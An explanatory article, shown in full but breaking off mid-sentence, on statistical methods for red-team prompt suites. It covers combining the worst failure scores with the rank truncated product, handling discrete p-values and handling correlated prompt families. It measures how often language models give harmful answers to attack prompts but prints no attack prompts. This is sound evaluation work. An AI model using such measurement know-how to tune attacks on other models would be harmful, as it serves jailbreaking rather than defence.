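# Combining only the highest failure scores in a red-team prompt suite: rank-truncated statistics and how many scores to keep

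## Why one would combine only the worst prompt scores

Red teaming a language model means attacking it on purpose to find out how it misbehaves before its users do. Testers often run the model on a prompt suite, a fixed set of several hundred or several thousand prompts. A well-trained model refuses most harmful requests, so the results are mostly harmless answers with a few failures. Statistical geneticists faced a similar problem when they searched for a few weak disease-related variants among hundreds of irrelevant ones. One of their tools is the rank truncated product (RTP), the product of the k smallest of L p-values, which they compare with what chance alone would produce. No one appears to have published a use of the RTP on a red-team suite. Its reliability there depends on how the prompt scores behave and how the tester chooses k.

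### From answers to failure scores

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce ninety-nine refusals and then a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt shows the behaviour under test. Testers cannot observe this probability directly, so they sample many answers and have a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) decide which count as failures. The number or share of failures is the prompt's failure score. Judges make mistakes, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) found that the choice of judge and cut-off can change which of two models looks safer.

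In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave a suite of 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. They sampled 10,000 answers to each request, and an automatic judge graded every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, with 0.75 or more counting as harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only one answer per request, always picking the most likely next word, it failed on 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, it had failed at least once on 74%, so testing one answer per request missed most of the requests it could fail on.

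Counting every prompt that ever fails creates a different problem, because the count rises with the number of answers sampled even if the model doesn't change. If each answer has a 1% chance of failing, about 63% of prompts will fail at least once in 100 answers, and the figure approaches 100% with more sampling. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that published attack success rates rise through repeated sampling alone when one success is enough to mark a prompt as broken. A failure score should therefore record both the number of failures and the number of answers sampled.

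### The mean, the maximum and the ten worst

Suppose a suite has 1,000 prompts, the model answers each one 100 times, and the developer tolerates a failure rate of 1%. The model fails at exactly that rate on 990 of the prompts and 4% of the time on the other ten. Suppose also that a run yields 1,030 failures in 100,000 answers. The ten highest failure counts for individual prompts are 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4, which total 51.

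Ten prompts failing at four times the tolerated rate raise the suite's mean failure rate to only 1.03%. Chance moves that mean by about 0.03 percentage points from run to run, so the shift is no larger than ordinary noise. Developers do report means. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an overall harmless response rate of 94.67% for single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, against 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. The text beside the table adds that most of the gap came from one area, illegal substances, which the two means alone don't show.

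The single worst score responds to one bad prompt, but it uses only 100 of the 100,000 answers, so luck affects it a great deal. Even in a suite with no bad prompts, the worst prompt will usually show 5 or 6 failures, so a score of 7 is hard to interpret.

Combining the ten worst scores is a compromise between using only the worst one and combining all 1,000. Chance variation in the individual scores partly cancels out, and the 990 uninformative prompts no longer obscure the rest. Vsevolozhskaya, Hu and Zaykin (2019), in *Detecting Weak Signals by Combining Small P-Values in Genetic Association Studies*, give the same reason for truncation in genetics. When many of the associations under study are probably spurious, they find it better to combine only some of them or to emphasize the smallest p-values.

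### Why the number of prompts must enter the calculation

Seven failures in 100 answers are neither many nor few until someone states a baseline. Given one, the score becomes a p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if the prompt fails at the baseline rate. For x failures in n independent answers and a baseline rate b, it is the upper tail of the binomial distribution:

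$$p = \sum_{i=x}^{n} \binom{n}{i} b^i (1-b)^{n-i}$$

The formula is general, and *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a study of planning in language models, uses it to decide whether a model beats random guessing. With a baseline failure rate of 1%, 7 failures in 100 give a p-value of 0.00007 and 4 failures give 0.018. If the developer had allowed 5%, the same 7 failures would give 0.23, which is unremarkable. The baseline can also be the failure rate of a reference model, such as the previous release, run on the same prompts, but the tester then has to compare two noisy counts.

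The global null hypothesis is that no prompt in the suite fails more than the baseline allows. A p-value of 0.00007 is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because the tester picked the smallest of 1,000 p-values. The chance that at least one of 1,000 prompts at the baseline reaches 7 failures is 1 − (1 − 0.00007)^1000, or about 7%.

Selection distorts the ten worst even more. Ten prompts chosen at random, all at the baseline, would produce about 10 failures in their 1,000 answers, and the chance of 51 would be far below one in a billion. The ten worst of 1,000 such prompts would produce about 44. To judge how unusual 51 is, one generates a full set of 1,000 scores under the global null hypothesis (a null draw), adds up the ten highest, and repeats this many times. The totals form the null distribution of the statistic, and about one null draw in a hundred reaches 51.

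| Summary of the invented suite | Observed | Typical if nothing is wrong | Chance of a value at least this high if nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 1.03% | 1.00% | about 17% |
| Worst prompt | 7 failures | 5 or 6 | about 7% |
| Ten worst prompts together | 51 failures | about 44 | about 1% |

Adding up counts is the crudest way to combine them. The RTP combines p-values instead, so a tester can include prompts with different baselines or different numbers of answers, but it needs the same correction. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues point out that the RTP with k = 1 reduces to the Šidák correction, the calculation just applied to the worst prompt, and that with k = L it becomes Fisher's method of combining all the p-values.

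Statisticians judge a test by two long-run frequencies, because a single run can make a method look better than it is. The false-alarm rate is how often the test rejects a true global null hypothesis, and the tester usually caps it, commonly at 5%. Power is how often the test rejects a false one. With a 5% cap, a test on the mean would detect the ten bad prompts in the invented suite in about one run in four, a test on the worst score in about four runs in ten, and a test on the ten worst scores in nearly three runs in four. The comparison is a little unfair to the worst-score test because failure counts are whole numbers. Rejecting at 7 failures would put its false-alarm rate just above 5%, so it rejects only at 8 or more, which puts the rate below 1%.

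Red-team suites often have low statistical power. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security vendor's research arm, Kaur (2026) calculates that AdvBench, a public suite of 520 prompts, has a 22.6% chance of detecting a drop in the average failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts for each of the two models being compared.

Keeping the ten highest scores (k = 10) works well for the invented suite because it contains ten bad prompts. If every prompt instead failed at 1.1% rather than 1%, the mean would be the better summary, because the whole suite would produce about 100 extra failures, more than three times the usual chance variation, while the total for the ten worst prompts would rise by only about two. If there were only one bad prompt and it failed a third of the time, its score would stand out on its own, and including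 the next nine would add mostly noise. A tester rarely knows beforehand which of these cases applies.

### Two conditions that strain the null distribution

The calculations above assume that the 1,000 scores vary independently and that the tester decided to keep the top ten before looking at them. In practice, both assumptions are often false.

Prompts come in families that share a template, a topic or an attack method, and members of a family tend to fail together. One weak template can therefore fill most of the top ten. For averages, Kaur estimates the effect using the standard correction for clustered samples. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, a suite carries about as much information as one 29% of its size with independent prompts. The effect on the highest scores may differ. Geneticists face the same problem because neighbouring variants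 on a chromosome are correlated, and they commonly handle it by generating null draws that preserve the correlation.

Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues call the choice of k "somewhat arbitrary" and note that a researcher may well try several values and keep the one with the smallest combined p-value. The researcher would then be selecting the most extreme result twice, first among prompts and then among values of k. If the tester of the invented suite had tried k = 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 and reported only the best result, the 1% in the table would no longer be correct. The adaptive rank truncated product (ARTP) is a version of the RTP that corrects for this second selection.

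### Testing for excess failure and estimating risk

Even a flawless test would show only whether the suite fails more than the baseline allows. The size of the risk of rare failures has to be estimated separately, and the ten worst scores are a poor basis for that estimate. In the invented suite, they show a failure rate of 5.1%, but the ten worst scores in a suite where every prompt fails at the baseline rate of 1% would show about 4.4%. Among 990 prompts at the baseline, three or four will reach 5 failures by chance, so some of the ten worst are ordinary prompts.

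Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that the model is safe either. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the opposite null hypothesis, that the model's failure rate is at or above a stated risk threshold, so a rejection is evidence for the model. With the global null hypothesis used here, a rejection is evidence against the model, and a test with a small suite or a badly chosen k can fail to reject even when the null is false. Kaur draws a similar distinction. AdvBench is too small to detect the halving described above, but zero failures in its 520 prompts would put a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, provided the prompts behave as independent trials.

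An estimate also needs a clearly defined target. Jones and colleagues distinguish the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one answer. These can differ widely for the same model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 requests and 100 answers to each. About 42% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer, but the paper warns that this best-of-100 rate does not estimate the probability that a single answer is harmful.

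Most of these quantities depend on where the prompts come from. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, observe that automated red teaming finds severe failures by shifting towards prompts that provoke them, so it cannot show how probable those failures are under an independently chosen distribution of prompts. Sampling from a realistic distribution can estimate that probability but requires an enormous number of samples. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) drew about 700,000 samples and fixed its decision rule in advance, with a 5% limit on the chance of any false conclusion across up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour. If no new kind turned up ten times or more, the rule would allow the conclusion that none occurred at a rate above about 0.003%, assuming the search missed nothing that common.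 A test on the ten worst prompts of a hand-built suite requires far less sampling, but its result applies only to the prompts in that suite.

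## The null distribution when k is fixed and scores are independent

The null distribution of the rank truncated product has an exact formula if the prompt scores are independent, the tester fixes k before the run, and each p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the global null hypothesis. Real suites often violate the first two conditions, but one needs the formula to see how much this affects the results. Failure counts usually violate the third condition, that the p-values are uniform.

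### From Fisher's product to the truncated products

The oldest method of combining p-values, which R. A. Fisher devised in the 1920s, adds up −ln p and relies on the p-values being uniform. If p is uniform on (0, 1), then −ln p follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. A p-value of 0.37 adds about 1 to the sum, a p-value of 0.05 about 3 and a p-value of 0.001 about 6.9. With L independent p-values, the sum follows Gamma(L, 1), the gamma distribution with shape L and scale 1. Its mean and variance both equal L. A small product of p-values means a large sum, so Fisher's test rejects when the sum is too large for Gamma(L, 1). Textbooks usually double the sum and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

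Fisher's method is good at adding up weak evidence. Zaykin, Zhivotovsky and colleagues (2002), in *Truncated Product Method for Combining p-values*, quote Robert Rosenthal's remark that two results of 0.06 are much stronger evidence than one of 0.05, and Fisher's method combines the two into a p-value of 0.024. But the method is poor at finding a few bad prompts in a large suite. With 1,000 prompts, the sum varies by about 32 from run to run through chance alone, which can easily hide the effect of ten moderately bad prompts.

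In 1951 Wilkinson proposed testing whether too many p-values fall below a threshold τ. Under the global null hypothesis, the number below τ is binomial. With 14 tests, for example, the chance that at least two are significant at the 5% level is then 15%. But a count gives a p-value of 0.049 the same weight as one of 0.00001.

The truncated product method (TPM) of Zaykin and colleagues joins the two ideas. It multiplies together all the p-values at or below τ and ignores the rest. Let W be that product, w its observed value (below 1), and m the number of p-values that happen to fall at or below τ. Then

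$$\Pr(W\le w)=\sum_{m=1}^{L}\binom{L}{m}(1-\tau)^{L-m}\left[w\sum_{s=0}^{m-1}\frac{(m\ln\tau-\ln w)^s}{s!}\,I(w\le\tau^m)+\tau^m\,I(w>\tau^m)\right]$$

where I(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The formula looks worse than it is. Given m, the p-values at or below τ are independent and uniform on (0, τ), so the distribution of their product is known, and the sum averages it over the binomial distribution of m. If τ = 1, only the term with m = L survives and the result is Fisher's test.

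Dudbridge and Koeleman published the RTP for genome scans in 2003, fixing the number of p-values to combine instead of the threshold. Konietschke gives a practical reason for this in *ranktruncated*, the documentation of an R function for the method. A geneticist can choose k from a hypothesis about the disease, and that choice does not depend on sample size. A red-teamer could likewise choose k from a guess at how many prompts are bad, whereas a bad prompt's chance of crossing a fixed threshold changes with the number of answers sampled.

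### Deriving the RTP null distribution

Sort the p-values so that p₍₁₎ is the smallest, and let W now be the product of the k smallest. Then −ln W does not follow Gamma(k, 1), the null distribution for Fisher's test on k independent prompts. The most obvious reason is that these k p-values were selected for being small. They are also dependent, even when the prompts are independent, because all of them must fall below p₍ₖ₊₁₎ and so are all small when it is small. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues give the correlation between any two of them, taken in random order, as 3(L − k)/(2 + k(L − 2) + 5L), which is 0.20 for the ten smallest of 1,000.

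The way round this is to hold p₍ₖ₊₁₎ fixed at some value t. The k smaller p-values, in random order, then behave as independent draws from the uniform distribution on (0, t). Dividing each by t gives k independent uniform draws on (0, 1), and Fisher's argument applies to those: the sum of −ln(p/t) follows Gamma(k, 1). The product of the original p-values is at most w exactly when this sum is at least ln(tᵏ/w). With G_k for the distribution function of Gamma(k, 1),

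$$\Pr(W\le w\mid t)=1-G_k\!\left(\ln\frac{t^k}{w}\right)$$

If tᵏ is smaller than w, the logarithm is negative, so G_k is zero and the probability is 1. This is correct because the product of k numbers below t cannot exceed tᵏ.

It remains to average over t. The (k+1)-th smallest of L independent uniform draws follows a Beta(k+1, L−k) distribution. If B⁻¹ is the inverse of its distribution function, then B⁻¹(u) turns a uniform number u into a draw of t, and the average becomes a single integral between 0 and 1:

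$$P_{\text{RTP}}=1-\int_0^1 G_k\!\left(\ln\frac{\left[B^{-1}(u)\right]^k}{w}\right)du$$

This form is due to Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues, though Dudbridge and Koeleman had already used the step of conditioning on the next p-value.

The integral reproduces the two special cases mentioned earlier. When k = 1, W is simply the smallest p-value and t is the second smallest. Either t is at most w, in which case W is too, or t is above w and the smallest p-value falls below w with probability w/t. Averaging over Beta(2, L−1) gives

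$$\left[1-(1-w)^L-Lw(1-w)^{L-1}\right]+Lw(1-w)^{L-1}=1-(1-w)^L$$

which is Šidák's correction. When k = L there is no next p-value, the upper limit t is 1, and the formula reduces to 1 − G_L(−ln w), Fisher's test.

Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues give an example with the p-values 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.7. With k = 4, the RTP gives a combined p-value of 0.047, which is smaller than any of the six. Ignoring that the four p-values were selected as the smallest would have given 0.013.

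### The ten smallest of 1,000

For a larger suite it helps to know what the sum of −ln p looks like when nothing is wrong. Heard (2021), in *Standardized Partial Sums and Products of p-Values*, shows that the sum over the k smallest has the same distribution as a sum of L independent exponential variables. The first k of these variables have mean 1, and for every i from k + 1 to L the i-th variable has mean k/i. The mean and variance follow at once:

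$$\text{mean}=k+k\,(H_L-H_k),\qquad \text{variance}=k+k^2\sum_{i=k+1}^{L}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

where H_n is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For L = 1,000 and k = 10, H_L is 7.485 and H_k is 2.929, so the mean is 10 + 45.6 = 55.6. The variance is 10 + 9.4 = 19.4 and the standard deviation 4.4.

The sum would have a mean of 10 if the ten p-values were unselected. The other 45.6 comes from picking the ten smallest, which in a typical null draw all lie below about 0.011. Fisher's test ignores this selection, so running it on the ten smallest p-values from a suite where the null holds would give a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁴. Under the correct null distribution, the sum has to reach about 63.2 to be significant at the 5% level and about 66.9 at the 1% level.

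The mean depends heavily on L, rising from 32.6 for 100 prompts to 78.6 for 10,000, while the standard deviation hardly changes. L must therefore be the number of prompts the tester actually ran, including any dropped before the write-up. Suppose someone runs 2,000 prompts, discards the 1,000 that produced the least interesting answers and enters L = 1,000. The sum for the ten worst then averages 62.5 when nothing is wrong, and a test at the 5% level rejects about 40% of the time.

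A TPM with a threshold of 0.01 also keeps ten p-values out of 1,000 on average, and its sum has nearly the same mean as the RTP's, 56.1. But its standard deviation is 17.9, four times that of the RTP. Each additional p-value below 0.01 adds at least 4.6 to the sum, so the TPM depends mostly on how many p-values fall below the threshold. The RTP always uses ten p-values, so it depends only on how small they are.

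The RTP is easy to compute with the integral above. Heard derives a closed formula, but it adds and subtracts enormous terms that nearly cancel, and ordinary computer arithmetic fails once there are more than 13 p-values. Konietschke's documentation carries a similar warning about large numbers of p-values. The integral avoids this problem. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues also describe a simulation that needs only two random numbers for each null draw, X from Beta(k+1, L−k) and Y from Gamma(k, 1). The combined p-value is the share of draws in which Y − k ln X is at least as large as the observed sum. The R package rtp includes the integral, a plain simulation and several other versions, so a tester can check one against another.

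Heard proves that a normal approximation to the null distribution becomes exact as L and k grow together, provided k grows fast enough. At k = 10, however, the null distribution still has a longer upper tail than the normal curve, so a normal cut-off for a 5% test would reject a true null nearly 6% of the time, and one for a 1% test about 1.7% of the time. There is little reason to accept that error when the exact calculation takes one line of code.

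### Failure counts are not uniform p-values

The results so far assume that p-values can take any value between 0 and 1. But a prompt that receives 100 answers can only have a whole number of failures from 0 to 100, so only 101 p-values are possible. *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values* (2025) points out that discrete tests tend to be conservative and that their p-values are not uniform under the null hypothesis.

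The effect on a red-team suite can be very large. The ten highest failure counts in the invented suite, from 7 down to 4, have p-values between 0.00007 and 0.018, and the sum of −ln p is 59.3. For this sum, the RTP formula gives a combined p-value of about 0.19, which is too large to raise concern, while null draws built from binomial counts give about 0.006.

The gap arises because the possible p-values are widely spaced. Among 1,000 uniform p-values the tenth smallest is typically about 0.01, but here five failures give 0.0034 and four give 0.018, with no value in between. When every prompt fails at the baseline rate, only three or four prompts in 1,000 reach five failures, so most of the top ten have a p-value of 0.018. The sum then averages about 47, compared with 55.6 under the uniform formula. A tester who used that formula with a nominal 5% limit would raise a false alarm in only about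 one suite in a thousand, but would miss many real increases in the failure rate.

The error is at least conservative, since p-values that are too large can only make the product too large. Simulating the null with binomial draws removes it. Randomized p-values also remove it. For a prompt with x failures, the randomized p-value is a random point between the chance of more than x failures and the chance of x or more. These p-values are exactly uniform for a prompt at the baseline, so the formula holds. However, two analysts using them on the same data can reach different conclusions, which is awkward in a safety report. The original error also shrinks as the number of answers per prompt rises, because the possible p-values move closer together.

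Neither remedy deals with prompts that fail much less often than the baseline. The global null hypothesis allows such prompts, and a well-trained model will have many, but both the formula and the binomial draws assume that every prompt fails at exactly the baseline rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 prompts never fail and the other 100 fail at the baseline rate. The ten smallest p-values then effectively come from a suite of 100. With randomized p-values, the sum of their negative natural logarithms averages about 32.6, which is more than five standard deviations below the mean that the formula gives for L = 1,000, and a real excess of failures would first have to make up that difference.

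Zhao, Small and Su (2017), in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative*, give an extreme example from a different setting, in which two of 100 p-values are 0.001 and the other 98 are practically 1. Fisher's test gives a combined p-value of 1 and the TPM gives 0.999, although the two small values look like clear signals. The analyst cannot just delete the 98 large ones, because that would be choosing the data after seeing them. Zhao, Small and Su instead keep the p-values below a threshold fixed in advance, divide each by the threshold, and treat only these rescaled values as the set of tests. With a threshold of 0.5, this lowers the TPM's combined p-value to 0.00005.

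### Two variants: ART and the conditional top-k test

Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, applies the same idea to a fixed number of p-values. The derivation of the RTP divides the k smallest p-values by t and then averages over t. Sood's test stops before the averaging. It divides each kept p-value by the next one up, p₍ₖ₊₁₎, and rejects at level α when

$$-2\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{p_{(j)}}{p_{(k+1)}}\;\ge\;\chi^2_{2k,\,1-\alpha}$$

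where the right-hand side is the upper cut-off of a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. L has dropped out. For k = 10 and α = 0.05, the sum of the logarithms has to reach 15.7 whether the suite has 100 prompts or 100,000.

The RTP tests the global null hypothesis about the whole suite, while Sood's test has a narrower null hypothesis, that none of the k prompts that came out worst exceeds the baseline. Its false-alarm rate is conditional on which prompts those are, so among all runs in which these particular ten prompts came out worst, at most 5% lead to a false rejection. A tester who intends to publish the ten worst prompts might well prefer a guarantee about that list. Rejecting the narrower hypothesis also rejects the global null hypothesis, which implies it.

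The test remains valid when many p-values are conservative, provided each p-value's density under its null hypothesis never decreases as p increases. Sood shows that the usual one-sided tests have this property. This covers testing a failure rate against a baseline, but discrete data such as failure counts need randomized p-values. Without randomization, the tenth and eleventh prompts will often be tied, and the ten kept p-values are then no longer a uniform sample between 0 and the eleventh.

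The conditional test discards the evidence in the size of p₍ₖ₊₁₎. Suppose the eleventh smallest of 1,000 p-values is 0.001 and the ten below it are spread evenly between 0 and 0.001. Eleven p-values that low would occur by chance in about one suite in a hundred million, yet the conditional test with k = 10 would show nothing unusual, because the ten are where one would expect them given the eleventh.

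| Method | 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.7 (k = 4) | Two of 0.001 and 98 close to 1 (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Šidák, smallest only | 0.35 | 0.095 |
| Fisher, all p-values | 0.021 | 1 |
| RTP | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| Conditional top-k | 0.83 | 0.000015 |

In the middle column, the evidence is that five of the six values are fairly small, and dividing by the fifth removes it. In the right-hand column, the next value is about 1, so dividing by it barely changes the smaller values, and the test doesn't have to correct for 98 irrelevant comparisons. Which situation a red-team suite resembles depends on k and on how sharply the worst prompts stand apart from the rest. If fifteen prompts are equally bad and k is ten, the eleventh p-value will be small too, and the conditional test will have little power.

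Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues considered dividing by the next p-value and decided against it because of this loss. Their alternative, augmented rank truncation (ART), puts the lost information back as a separate term. It works with the k-th p-value in place of the next one:

$$A_k=-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln p_{(i)}+(k-1)\ln p_{(k)}+G_\lambda^{-1}\!\left(1-B_k(p_{(k)})\right)$$

The first two terms together are the sum of −ln(p₍ᵢ₎/p₍ₖ₎) over the k − 1 smallest p-values, which follows Gamma(k−1, 1) by the argument already given. The last term measures how small p₍ₖ₎ is. B_k is the distribution function of Beta(k, L−k+1), the law of p₍ₖ₎ under the null hypothesis, so 1 − B_k(p₍ₖ₎) is a uniform number that is close to 1 when p₍ₖ₎ is surprisingly small. The inverse gamma function then turns it into a Gamma(λ, 1) variable. The two parts are independent, so their sum follows Gamma(k−1+λ, 1), and the combined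 p-value is

$$P_{\text{ART}}=1-G_{k-1+\lambda}(A_k)$$

The constant λ sets the weight given to p₍ₖ₎. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues set it to (k−1)(H_L − H_{k−1}), the mean of −(k−1) ln p₍ₖ₎ under the null hypothesis. For the ten smallest of 1,000 p-values, λ is about 41.9, and A_k follows a gamma distribution with shape 50.9.

ART is a separate test, not an approximation to the RTP, although the two usually agree closely. For the six p-values in the table, ART gives 0.045 and the RTP gives 0.047. ART's main advantage is that it needs no integral, only functions that any statistics package has. Like the RTP, it assumes uniform p-values, so raw failure counts and prompts far below the baseline make it conservative too.

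### What a rejection establishes

Rejecting the global null hypothesis means only that at least one prompt in the suite fails more than the baseline allows. Zaykin and colleagues argue that a TPM rejection also lets one declare that at least one hypothesis is false among those with p-values at or below τ. Mogensen and Markussen (2021), in *Too Many, Too Improbable*, describe the RTP in the same way, with at least one false hypothesis among those with the k smallest p-values.

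If the scores are independent, a rejection supports the stronger reading that at least one of the k kept prompts is bad. This conclusion is wrong only if the test rejects while all k kept prompts are at or below the baseline. The test statistic is then the product of the k smallest p-values among the prompts that are not bad. There are at most L such prompts, so this product falls below the cut-off for L prompts at most 5% of the time. A tester who rejects with k = 10 can therefore say that the ten worst prompts include at least one bad one, and will be wrong in at most 5% of suites.

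We cannot tell from the rejection which prompt is bad. The RTP rejects at the 5% level for the six p-values in the table, yet the smallest is 0.07, so no single test would be significant even without a correction for having run six. Identifying a bad prompt takes a further step called closed testing, in which we declare a prompt bad if a valid test rejects the hypothesis about that prompt and every joint hypothesis that includes it. This keeps the chance of wrongly declaring even one prompt bad below 5%.

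A suite of 1,000 prompts has about 10³⁰¹ joint hypotheses, too many to test one by one. Zaykin and colleagues found a shortcut for the TPM. Among all groups of a given size that contain a particular prompt, the one with the largest other p-values gives the weakest evidence, so if the test rejects that group, it rejects the others too. This requires only one test per group size, or at most 1,000 tests for one prompt and a million for the suite. Mogensen and Markussen prove that a similar shortcut works for a large family of combination tests. They also give a fast algorithm for computing a lower bound on the number of false hypotheses in a chosen set. In a red-team report, "at least four of these ten prompts exceed the baseline" would be more useful than a single combined p-value, though the bound may be no higher than one if the suite's signals are weak.

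## What dependence between scores does to the null distribution

The cut-offs for the rank truncated product are calculated for independent scores, so the stated false-alarm rate can be wrong when a suite contains families of related prompts.

### A suite of copied prompts

Suppose that 1,000 prompts are really 100 families, each consisting of one prompt copied ten times. The tester samples one set of answers per family and gives all ten copies the same score. The families are independent of each other, every prompt fails at the baseline rate, and each p-value on its own is uniform. With k = 10, the ten smallest p-values are ten copies of the smallest of 100, so the statistic is

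$$-\ln W=-10\ln p_{\min}$$

This sum reaches the 5% cut-off of 63.2 when p_min is at most e^(−6.32), or 0.0018. The chance that at least one of 100 independent p-values is that small is 1 − (1 − 0.0018)^100, or about 16%. The sum reaches the 1% cut-off of 66.9 when p_min is at most 0.00124, which happens in about 12% of suites. It still reaches the 0.1% cut-off of 71.4 in 7.6% of suites.

Copying lowers the mean of the statistic from 55.6 to 51.9 but raises its standard deviation from 4.4 to 12.8, because chance variation no longer averages out over ten separate prompts. The upper tail also shrinks much more slowly. For independent prompts, raising the cut-off from 66.9 to 71.4 cuts the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%. For the copies, the chance of exceeding x is roughly 100e^(−x/10), so a tenfold reduction takes 23 units instead of 4.5. The error in the false-alarm rate therefore grows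 as the level gets stricter. The rate is three times too high at 5%, twelve times too high at 1% and 76 times too high at 0.1%. The correct cut-offs for this suite would be 75.8, 92.1 and 115.1.

Smaller families do less harm, though still a good deal, and much larger ones can push the error the other way:

| 1,000 prompts, k = 10 | False alarms at nominal 5% | At nominal 1% | At nominal 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
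| All independent | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 500 pairs of copies | 10% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| 100 families of ten copies | 16% | 12% | 7.6% |
| 10 families of 100 copies | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

In the last row there are only ten chances for an extreme p-value, so the test rejects too rarely at the 5% level, yet it still rejects eight times too often at the 0.1% level. Whether dependence makes the rank truncated product conservative therefore depends on the size of the families, on k and on the level.

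The effect of dependence on the false alarm rate varies with k. In the suite with 100 families of ten, at a nominal 5%, Šidák's correction (k = 1) gives a false alarm in 0.5% of suites and Fisher's method (k = 1,000) in about 29%. *Truncated Cauchy Combination Test* (Chen, Xu and Gao, 2025) reports the same contrast under less extreme dependence, in simulations that combined 100 tests with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. At a nominal 5%, the test on the smallest p-value gave false alarms 4.2% of the time and Fisher's method 19.5%. At a nominal 0.01%, Fisher's method gave them 9.3% of the time, about 930 times the nominal rate.

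A rejection is also hard to interpret when the test assumes independence. Vovk, Wang and Wang (2020) point out in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* that such a test is a joint test of the null hypothesis and independence. With only one set of p-values, we cannot tell which of the two has failed.

### Removing the correlation first

If the tester knows how the scores are correlated, one remedy is to transform them into independent ones and apply the usual formula to those. Each p-value first becomes a z-score, z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Let R be the correlation matrix of the z-scores under the null hypothesis. The Cholesky factor of R is the lower-triangular matrix C for which CCᵀ = R, and

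$$y=C^{-1}z$$

has uncorrelated components. If the z-scores are jointly normal, uncorrelated also means independent, so the new p-values 1 − Φ(yᵢ) satisfy the conditions of the exact formula. For two prompts with correlation ρ, the transformation leaves the first score alone and removes from the second what the first predicts:

$$y_1=z_1,\qquad y_2=\frac{z_2-\rho z_1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

The result depends on the order of the prompts. Take z-scores of 3 and 2 with a correlation of 0.8. With the larger score first, y is (3, −0.67), and Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.008. With the smaller first, y is (2, 2.33) and the combined p-value is 0.002. The transformation y = QΛ^(−1/2)Qᵀz, where R = QΛQᵀ, Q holds the eigenvectors and Λ the eigenvalues, treats all prompts alike and gives 0.003 here. All three procedures are valid if the tester chooses one before seeing the scores. However,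 each transformed score mixes the scores of several prompts, so the ten smallest transformed p-values no longer identify the ten worst prompts.

A more serious difficulty is estimating the 499,500 pairwise correlations in a suite of 1,000 prompts. With fewer than about 1,000 repeated evaluations, an unrestricted estimate of the correlation matrix has no inverse. The tester can assume a single correlation within each family, but errors in that number matter a lot when prompts are near-copies. If the true correlation within families of ten is 0.90 and the tester uses 0.95, the transformation divides the variance of the differences within a family by 0.05 instead of 0.10, so 900 of the 1,000 transformed scores have twice the variance they should. The ten most extreme would then nearly always look alarming. With exact copies, R has no inverse, and the tester has to drop the duplicates.

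The correlation between scores depends on what changes when the tester repeats the evaluation, so the tester also has to specify this. If the model and the judge stay the same and the tester samples every answer afresh, two prompts have independent failure counts, however similar their wording. If a weak template then raises ten prompts above the baseline, that is a real departure from the null hypothesis, and rejecting is correct. Scores are correlated under the null hypothesis when the repetitions also include, for example, new training runs of the same model or judge errors that affect a whole family.

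Finally, joint normality is a strong condition. Failure counts with an expected value of 1 are far from normal, and even scores that are each normal can be extreme together more often than a joint normal distribution allows. Gui, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests*, simulated five test statistics from a multivariate t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. When its correlation parameter is zero, the z-scores are uncorrelated, so decorrelation would change nothing, but the statistics share a random scale that makes them large together. Fisher's method had a tolerable false alarm rate of 6.3% at a nominal 5%, but a rate of 2.2% at a nominal 0.05%.

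### Rules that hold under any dependence

Some combination rules need no correlation matrix because they limit false alarms under every possible form of dependence. The best known is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by L. Rüger extended it in 1978 to the k-th smallest:

$$P=\frac{L}{k}\,p_{(k)}$$

The proof uses Markov's inequality. Under the null hypothesis, the expected number of p-values at or below kα/L is at most kα, whatever their dependence, because expectations add even for dependent quantities. The probability that k or more p-values are at or below kα/L is therefore at most kα/k = α.

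For L = 1,000 and k = 10, the rule multiplies the tenth smallest p-value by 100 and rejects at the 5% level if that p-value is at most 0.0005. If the prompts were independent, a threshold of 0.0054 would be enough, so protecting against every form of dependence makes the threshold about eleven times smaller. The stricter threshold can be necessary in practice. In the suite of 100 families of ten copies, the tenth smallest p-value equals the smallest of the 100 family p-values, and it is at most 0.0005 in 4.9% of suites, just under the permitted 5%.

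Markov's inequality also gives a safe cut-off for the rank truncated product itself. For any constant a,

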